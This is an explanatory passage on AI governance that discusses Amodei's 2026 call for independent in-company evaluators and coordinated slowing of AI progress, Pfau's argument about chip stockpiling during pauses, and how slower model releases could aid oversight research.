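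In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that asked for independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed and promised to match that commitment. Evaluators inside a company could see evidence that the public can't, which would help with disputes like the one over Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The other two measures would slow progress, which evaluators alone don't, but they depend on rivals agreeing.

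The usual reply is that delay helps only if people use the time. Pfau argues that if the race to build AI had begun later, companies would have expanded their supply of chips faster once it started, leaving alignment researchers a smaller share of the time before superintelligence. He adds that this conclusion could change depending on how much the later start sped up the race and how much small-scale alignment research it allowed. Similarly, if companies stockpile chips during a pause, it could end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities, the situation in which researchers would get the least warning.

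A pause would help some oversight research more than the rest. Every month, people finish research projects that existing models weren't trained on, but each new model with more recent training data has been trained on some of them. If companies released models less often, researchers would have more unseen projects for testing each model and more time to study it before the next one came out. But debate experiments need capable critics, and researchers learn less from them if they can't use the newest models.

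Resources don't move to safety automatically either. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, most of the freed computing power went to other models. An agreement to slow down would therefore do more for oversight if it also reserved computing power for these experiments and gave outside researchers access to the models companies hold back.
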